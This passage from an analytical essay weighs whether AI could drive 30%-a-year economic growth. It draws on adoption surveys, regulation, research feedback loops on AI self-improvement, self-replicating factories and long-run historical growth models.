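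The weak-link problem also applies to spending on automated goods. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-19th century to under half a second in the late 20th. Despite this gain of more than 20,000-fold, electricity generation is only about 2% of Britain's GDP today. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way while people spend more on other things, such as human relationships.

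Light was only one product, and people could spend their money on many others. If AI could do nearly all work, it would also make most of those other products. Coyle's argument is therefore strong when applied to AI that handles only office work, but weaker against the conditional claim, which assumes AI that can do nearly all work.

The assumption about cyber incidents is stricter than necessary. Attacks would have to destroy about 15% of a year's output to reduce growth from 30% to 10%. In the worst year of the Great Depression, US output fell by about 13%. An attack that closed a few banks for a week would hardly affect annual growth.

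Explosive progress in research would help but isn't necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's model with fixed technology also reaches 30% growth if AI workers are cheap enough. Moll and Imas therefore overstate their case if they mean that every growth model needs all five assumptions.

A list of five requirements can also make the outcome look less likely than it is, because the requirements are not independent. If each had a 60% chance of holding, treating them as independent would give only an 8% chance that all five hold. AI good enough to take over messy jobs across the whole economy would probably be good enough to automate a lot of research, and an economy full of such AI would offer investors high returns.

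Even among Anthropic's published economic scenarios, only the most dramatic has double-digit growth. Coyle lists the scenarios as "modest" growth of 2.4% a year, "substantial" growth of 5.4% and "extreme" growth of 15.4%. Moll and Imas suggest a baseline just below the middle scenario.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

Surveys give very different estimates of how many firms use AI. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share that said yes stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. Yotzov and colleagues questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January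 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results, gives the American figure as 78%.

Much of the difference comes from who answers and what counts as use. Most American firms are tiny, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives a lower figure than one that weights firms by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

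Estimates of adoption also depend heavily on how the survey question is worded, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which might exclude a manager drafting emails. It now asks about use in any business function. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the old question that firms using AI accounted for only 11% of employment, and that this share had recently fallen. Within weeks, the new question gave a figure almost three times as high.

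| Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted equally (Census Bureau) | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| US firms, weighted by employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers, about their own jobs (Federal Reserve) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

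Adoption is rising fairly quickly even on the strictest measure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old survey question. Under the new question, firms expected the share using AI to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. On a logistic curve, that pace would take adoption from 10% to 90% of firms in about nine years, which is fast enough for explosive growth if the gain from using AI is large. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg, 2026) reports that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI by August 2026.

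A firm counts as an adopter however little it uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of adopters use AI in three business functions or fewer. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its programme for American small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, but only about 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most owners, so even the 15% may be high for small firms generally. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) uses the phrase "wide but shallow" to summarise how economists have described AI adoption to the Federal Reserve.

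The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI tripled what they got done in those hours, their total output in a 40-hour week would rise by only 7.5%. AI that worked without supervision would not have this limit, because the amount it produced would not depend on how many hours people spent using it. Current surveys therefore measure how fast firms adopt AI as a tool, but provide very little evidence of how fast they would adopt AI workers.

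### Effects on output so far

Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of the executives they surveyed reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. @IT gives the average productivity effect as 0.29%. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. The average expected output gain, the most relevant figure here, amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

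Executives know their own firms far better than an outside economist does, and the survey is unusually large and consistent across countries. But it leaves out firms that don't exist yet, and executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week may know little about what it will be able to do in 2028. Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the recent past is prone to major errors when technology changes so quickly. Their results are evidence against a boom from AI similar to today's, but at most weak evidence against the conditional claim, because nobody asked the executives what they would do with software that could replace most of their staff.

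Another survey, of nearly 750 American corporate executives, found more visible benefits. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports positive but uneven productivity gains. Their later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, reports that the measured gains were smaller than executives perceived and came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. The gap could mean that the benefits take time to appear in the accounts, as in the J-curve, or that executives overestimate the benefits because they like the tool.

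Large gains should be easiest to find in software development, because programmers took up AI early and computers can check much of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. We would expect this pattern from a weak link. If coding took a little over a third of the time needed for each release, and the rest of the work didn't speed up, making coding 2.8 times faster would raise releases by about 30%.

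Whether stronger AI would follow the same pattern depends on what makes up the other two thirds. Better AI could also test the software and fix its faults, which would raise releases further, but downloads might stay flat because users would have no more time to try new apps. Rinehart (2026) argued more generally in testimony to the US Senate that faster tasks do not automatically make a firm more productive, because so much depends on complementary investments.

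Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) gives an early estimate of about 1.9% for economy-wide productivity growth in America in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. Output grew by 2.2% while employment barely rose, but AI need not be the reason. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, and tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from low-productivity industries. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero once they excluded the effect of heavy investment.

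Economists interpret the later data differently. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas took a large upward revision to the official figures as an early sign of gains from AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Neither reading can be very firm, because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate its effect indirectly from differences between industries. Their baseline model suggests that AI raises productivity.

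Imas sees gains in the data but doubts that growth will reach double digits soon. These views are consistent, because a few tenths of a point of extra productivity growth would be very good for the United States but only about a hundredth of what explosive growth requires. Carollo and colleagues also expect large and lasting effects, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

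### Regulation as a form of delay

Governments, like firms, can slow deployment, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe several ways. A government could restrict the largest training runs, which are easy to find because they need so much hardware. It could interpret copyright law so strictly that developers ran short of data. It could also ban AI from working without human supervision in settings such as courtrooms or hospitals.

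Some laws already require a human professional to make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed physician or other qualified professional, not software, make any decision to deny, delay or reduce care on medical grounds. Illinois has reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals since August 2025. They may use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions. Neither law prevents AI from doing most of the work around the decision. How much these laws limit output depends on how long the professional must spend on each case. A reviewer who needs only a minute limits it much less than a therapist who has to be present for an hour.

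Erdil and Besiroglu think the regulation of AI will resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Governments could restrict nuclear power stations without giving up much, because they had other ways to make electricity. Nuclear weapons offered such an advantage over rivals that arms control never fully stopped their spread. AI could bring both military power and enormous wealth, so any agreement to restrict it would be under constant pressure. Falling costs would make such an agreement even harder to maintain. If better algorithms halved the computation a given system needed every year, a training run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years, even if hardware prices stayed the same.

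Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers throughout, and Parliament repealed the bans when they had plainly failed.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than Erdil and Besiroglu draw from it. England wanted to use the machines at home and only tried to keep foreigners from having them. Its failure shows that it is hard to stop a profitable technology from spreading abroad, but a hospital regulator only has to control what local hospitals do, which is much easier. It needs no treaty, and it faces little military pressure to give way, since relying on human therapists doesn't put a country at a military disadvantage. For work of this kind, nuclear energy looks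 like the better comparison.

Restrictions on a few industries would not by themselves keep growth below 30%. If the law held a fifth of the economy to 2% growth, the rest would have to grow by 37% for the total to reach 30%. That is only somewhat harder for an economy already capable of 30%. The restricted industries would hold back growth more over time, because Baumol's cost disease would raise their share of the economy.

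Restrictions in most of the world would also delay explosive growth less than one might expect. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output deploys AI freely and grows by 40% a year, while every other country grows by 3%. World growth would be about 12% in the first year. It would pass 30% in the eighth, when the fast-growing country would produce nearly three quarters of world output. Other governments would face great pressure to relax their rules long before then.

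Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because it would have to last for several decades across much of the world. A much shorter delay could make a forecast with a deadline wrong. For example, if explosive growth would otherwise have begun in 2040, a ten-year delay from licensing rules and court cases would make Barnett lose his bet with Caplan.

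## Could AI research and automated factories grow without waiting for wider adoption?

Slow deployment would matter much less if explosive growth could start in a few industries that adopt AI immediately. AI developers will readily use their own systems, and a robot manufacturer can use its robots to make more robots. Hospitals and insurers could take decades to adopt AI without slowing down AI developers or robot manufacturers. Whether these early adopters could start explosive growth depends on how strongly each industry's output feeds back into its own growth and how much of the economy it makes up.

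### AI that improves AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the research loop. As AI systems get better at AI research, they add to the effective workforce of researchers, which then develops better systems. Other technologies have similar loops. Engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips, for example, yet economic growth has stayed at its usual rate. To speed up growth, a loop has to be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

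In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the developer has a fixed stock of chips. If a better algorithm halves the computation an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of efficiency. To put this in the notation of growth models, let A be the efficiency of AI software. Research input is proportional to A, so

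growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − φ)

and growth speeds up if λ/φ is above 1. That is a demanding condition. The economy as a whole could manage with a ratio of 0.32 because its machines and AI workers would multiply too, but here the number of chips stays the same.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ/φ is 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, and efficiency rises 32-fold in under three years. If λ/φ is 2/3, each doubling takes about 40% longer, and the same gain takes 11 years.

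Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for an explosion, which divides the historical rate of improvement in algorithms by the growth rate of the research inputs behind them. A ratio above 1 passes the test. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measured those inputs by the number of human researchers and concluded that AI software probably passes.

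But the result depends heavily on which estimate of progress one uses. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bring together several estimates, and they assume that research effort triples each year. The last column below combines the two. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.)

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
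|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of development | 2.1 |

The test also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, AI research speeds itself up only if AI learns to do more kinds of research tasks and also needs less computation for each one. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks people still did would hold research back, and if it only learned to do more tasks, the same chips would have to cover all of them.

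Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The limit that human-only tasks place on research rises faster, by 3.45 doublings. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulation runs, including none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out chips for experiments, so if they are a serious constraint, 49% overstates the probability of an explosion.

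The time each improvement takes may also limit growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that AI capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the time each round of self-improvement takes shrinks towards zero. He also points out that many recent models describe increasing amounts of AI labour rather than increasingly intelligent AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle limits a fast self-improvement loop, and that rising research difficulty can end it.

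These limits rule out infinite growth, but they still allow very fast progress, and explosive economic growth requires far less than infinite growth. For example, if three successive systems each took six months to develop and brought twofold, fourfold and eightfold improvements, capability would rise 64-fold in 18 months.

### Loops that support each other

Explosive growth does not require software progress to accelerate by itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several technologies improve each other and higher output pays for more research. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In this model, growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns.

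Two feedback loops can sustain each other even if each is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. If either technology stood still, the other's growth would slow, because its rate of progress would rise by a smaller percentage than its level. But when both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for growth to accelerate. With more technologies, growth can accelerate if the matrix of these responses has a largest eigenvalue above 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

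In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This is the most direct challenge to the slow-deployment objection, because almost all the rest of the economy could carry on as before. However, the simulation is simple, and it assumes the full automation of software research, so it does not show when the six years would start. Bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation matters as much here as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

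Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress without the others: about 50% for software, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. The loops with higher odds are slower, since a developer can install a better algorithm overnight but needs years to build a chip factory.

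### Would scarce chips stop the loop?

AI researchers need chips both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computation in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting to use them.

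How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. If the two were equally important and had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited thinking would at most double the pace of research, just as unlimited office work at most doubled output in the two-task economy. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computation, but their results were inconclusive. As an inexpensive alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

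More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. That would ease the shortage of computing power unless experiments have to grow along with the systems they are meant to improve. Nobody outside the AI laboratories seems to know whether they do.

Scarce chips could also weaken the loop because, as Erdil warns, many new algorithms work only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

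C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. Real algorithms are probably less restrictive, but tests that treat all past progress as independent of scale will overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock.

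Money could relieve the shortage. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI chips already grows about 3.3-fold a year. The leading AI companies' revenue grows around threefold a year, and investors add much more. This loop can operate within a single company's budget before AI visibly affects GDP.

However, it makes AI research depend on the outside world again, because new chips need factories, data centres and electricity. The Economist reported that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A developer may still wait years for a grid connection, even if it adopts every new model immediately.

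### How strong the research loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency once, as in the middle row of the table, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

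The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, so the acceleration would not sustain itself.

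Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and speeding up individual tasks does not speed up research as a whole by as much. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would amount to 2–4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort only triples, a 1.4-fold rise in effort is enough to double efficiency, and the loop would already sustain itself on the 9% figure. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since AI agents began to do much of the coding, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% figure is also an average over 16 points, so it would hide any recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points,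 the gain would average about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

Most of the other evidence consists of figures that developers have published about themselves:

| Self-reported figure | Developer | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimate that AI makes them about 4 times as productive | Anthropic | People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them |
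| Code merged per engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | More code need not mean more research progress |
| In April 2026 a Claude model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic | A good decision is only one step in a research project |
| The share of research computation used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | It measures how much AI the company uses, not what the AI achieves |

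The 100-fold rise is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share must have started below 1% to grow that much. The figures are good evidence that developers adopt their own AI quickly, as the reply to slow deployment assumes, but much weaker evidence of how many useful discoveries that AI makes. In developers' own tests, models beat people at well-defined optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

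Success at such problems might bring only a short burst of progress. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, eliminating the computation used by one only doubles overall efficiency. For further gains, AI would have to improve the other process, and changes to it might be harder to test automatically.

### Factories that build more of themselves

Once AI could do human work, an industrial boom would need no further breakthroughs. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year.

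He begins with input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the makers of that machinery need aluminium. Other tables record the equipment and buildings each industry uses. If robots and chips replace workers, these industries can produce everything they need to make copies of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. In a simple case, if mines, power stations and factories worth $100 million could produce $70 million of additional equipment a year after replacing what wore out, they could grow by 70% a year.

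The table converts Binder's doubling times to annual growth rates. The row for 30% growth is there for comparison.

| Case | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate, ignoring construction delays | About 1 year | 100% |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | 52% |
| Clean electricity replaces fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one | 41–59% |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 30% |
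| Electricity generation, first doubling | About 4 years | 19% |

Construction delays lengthen the one-year doubling time, but it stays well below two years. Even making robots ten times as expensive would not significantly change the growth rate, because robots and their chips make up only a small part of what the economy produces. Binder adds that a $30,000 robot replacing round-the-clock labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

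Other models give a similar order of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machine intelligence is in wide use.

Binder's most questionable assumption is that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots well enough to do physical work. He argues that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. But Moravec's paradox suggests that picking up a slippery pipe may still be harder for a machine than designing one. A twenty-year gap between AI office workers and capable robots would delay the industrial boom by twenty years.

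A few remaining human tasks would be less of a problem. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could rise 20-fold before it ran short of workers, provided that everyone displaced from the other tasks could learn the remaining one. They might all be able to learn to inspect welds, but retraining millions of people to repair chip-making machines would take much longer.

The input-output method has had some success. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented it, forecast America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But industry changed little in those five years compared with the change Binder expects.

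The one-year figure also describes an economy that makes almost nothing except machines, materials and energy. In 2019 the United States had about $3.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, much of it in homes, shops and offices. At that ratio, growth could not exceed 29% a year even if people consumed nothing. Binder's economy grows faster because it leaves out most of these buildings, so its growth rate should not be mistaken for GDP growth.

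### Energy, land and the speed of building

Land and energy limits leave enough room for an industrial explosion to begin. If energy use and built-up land rose in step with output, an economy growing at 30% a year would reach Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold limit on land after about 18 years and their thousandfold limit on energy after about 26. An economy that doubled every year would reach them in about seven and ten years. Explosive growth could therefore start but end fairly soon, unless output came to depend much less on land and energy.

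Minerals are unlikely to run out sooner. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but electricity could replace it.

The speed of building is a more immediate problem. General-purpose robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce today. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and prices of physical goods rise at first as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. So the early years of an industrial explosion might fall short of 30% growth even if everything went well.

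The closest precedent is China, whose economy grew by 15% a year at its best. An automated economy would have to grow about twice as fast. China had to move workers from farms to factories and train them, which an automated economy would not have to do. China could also copy methods that had already worked elsewhere, but so could Binder's robot factories, since he assumes no new technology. Still, China's record is weak evidence that power stations, ports and chip factories could be built twice as fast.

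Erdil and Besiroglu cite limits on land and energy, and the difficulty of expanding capital quickly, as reasons not to be highly confident in explosive growth. Capital seems the most serious problem for a forecast that gives a date, because a few years of capital shortages would delay the boom even if the world had ample land and sunlight.

### Would a boom in these industries raise GDP by 30%?

A sudden acceleration in AI research could leave GDP growth almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI that gets better at improving algorithms and AI that gets better at useful work in general. Progress might be fast in software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but remain slow in messier work.

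Even if the research produced valuable goods, a small industry would struggle to raise total economic growth by much. Suppose AI companies and their suppliers produce 2% of output and the rest of the economy grows by 2% in a year. For total growth to reach 30%, the AI industry would have to contribute about 28 percentage points. Since it makes up only 2% of output, it would have to grow by about 1,400% that year, to 15 times its size.

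| Industry's share of output | Increase needed in one year to add 28 points |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57-fold |
| 2% | 15-fold |
| 10% | 3.8-fold |
| 20% | 2.4-fold |
| 50% | 1.6-fold |

The top row is relevant to forecasts of world output because an industry worth 2% of the American economy is worth only about 0.5% of the world's.

Like new firms that outgrow slow adopters, the industry could instead double its output every year. If prices stayed fixed, this would push total growth past 30% in the sixth year. If AI prices fell as fast as output rose, however, the industry's share of the economy would stay at 2%, and doubling its output every year would add only 2 points to growth. Information technology has behaved much like this, with a shrinking share of business income. Research on its own is therefore unlikely to produce 30% growth, though it could develop the AI that other industries need.

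Factories and robots have a better chance because investment already makes up about a fifth of American output. If investment doubled in a year and everything else stayed the same, GDP would rise by 20% and investment would become a third of the total. Another doubling the next year would raise GDP by 33%. Falling prices would reduce these figures too. Binder does not convert his physical growth rates to GDP because he expects goods made entirely by machines to become exponentially cheaper.

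Doubling all investment would also involve many industries, including construction, steel, shipping and electricity, and would require permits for thousands of sites. A government could delay those permits for years without restricting AI itself. Still, an industrial boom could go ahead while most schools, courts and hospitals worked much as they do now.

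## What does the history of economic growth suggest?

The models of AI workers, automated research and self-building factories all take the inside view. The outside view gives different answers depending on how far back one looks. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, even as engines, electricity and computers spread. That record makes 30% growth look very unlikely. But growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, so a further increase would fit the pattern.

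### The short record and the long one

American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* reports that annual growth in American GDP has exceeded 3.5% only twice since 2001, in 2004, at the start of a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected information technology to raise growth by now.

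Over the longer record, by contrast, growth has accelerated. In the estimates that Davidson cites, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500.

The steady record is of income per person in the richest countries, while the accelerating one is of total world output, which also grows with population. Until about 1500, population grew enormously but living standards barely rose. Still, Davidson finds that growth in income per person in England, France and the United States has also accelerated over the centuries, so population is not the whole explanation.

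### Projecting steady growth

Davidson found that economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly extrapolate from data after 1900 and usually assume a constant long-run growth rate. In two statistical forecasts he examined, income per person grows by about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Growth of 30% a year would be more than 25 standard deviations above the average, so it is practically impossible under these forecasts. But that result comes from assuming a constant rate, which the same models would fit even to data that clearly accelerated.

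He also cites a 2018 survey in which experts expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year. None gave more than a 10% chance that growth would average over 6% a year until 2100. They probably doubted that growth would explode, but the question was about an average. Seventy years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth would average only about 5%, so an expert who expected that could have given the same answers. The survey also showed them growth figures only for the 20th century and did not mention AI.

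The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth driven by information technology. Of his seven tests on American data, five found no such signs, and the other two suggested that growth would explode, but only around 2100. Davidson treats this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not in the second half of the century. Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, before the recent boom in AI.

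### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) treats history as a series of modes, each with its own steady growth rate. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually dominates it, as farming overtook hunting. He fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
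|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | At least 9.2 by 2000 |

Each growth mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumes the next mode would bring a similar jump, which would shorten the doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks. At that pace, output would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, which is hard to take literally.

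His forecast of when this might happen depends on measuring time in doublings of output. Industry has lasted more doublings than hunting or farming did, so the next mode looks overdue. Measured in years, a transition soon looks unlikely, because two transitions in about 12,000 years come to less than a 2% chance per century. Two transitions are far too few to show which measure is better.

The forecast puts industry's natural doubling time at 6.3 years, which implies that growth should have been rising towards 12% a year. But Roodman notes that world output took 19 years to double after 2000. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* suggests, more modestly, that the current growth mode may stay fairly slow but a much faster one could still begin.

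### Roodman's fitted curve

Roodman assumes a smooth acceleration instead of separate modes. In its simplest form, his equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is gross world product and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now only weeks away, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. Roodman reports in a blog post for Open Philanthropy that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

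His own model adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, he finds a B of 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, and a rise in output of about 66-fold raises it tenfold. In the model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

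Roodman does not believe this literally. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if the economy destroyed natural resources it needs.

The date is so early largely because the model overestimates current growth. Davidson finds that its median growth rate for 2019 is 7.1%, more than twice the actual rate. Without random shocks, output becomes infinite after 1/(B × the continuously compounded growth rate) years. That happens in the mid-2040s if growth in 2019 is 7.1%, but around 2080 if it is 3%.

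Davidson built a model to correct this problem. It starts from the recent growth rate and runs in steps, each lasting until world output has risen 1.6-fold. At each step it picks a past change in the growth rate at random, favouring recent ones, and multiplies the current rate by it. If growth once went from 2% to 3%, for example, the model might multiply the current rate by 1.5.

| Chance that growth has exceeded 30% | Roodman's model | Davidson's model |
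|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |

Davidson's model also gives a 15% chance that growth never explodes. He considers Roodman's dates too early and his own somewhat too late. Neither model includes information about AI, so the fifty-year gap between their median dates comes only from changes in the statistics.

### How much the ancient data can show

Both Hanson and Roodman rely on estimates of output thousands of years ago, which are mostly guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one widely used set of population figures, for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. A single rise in the growth rate, spread over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, fits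 the data at least as well as steady acceleration.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. Whether the longer record implies acceleration depends heavily on the population at the start of that period. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would imply a 13,000-fold increase, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the starting figure is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives an earlier increase of about 100-fold, which is believable without any acceleration.

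Christiano still preferred a smooth but noisy acceleration. He argued that a model with separate modes has more adjustable parameters but fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a transition could easily take a few centuries, and that the centuries after 1500 were unusual. For example, potatoes and maize from the Americas gave populations elsewhere a one-time boost.

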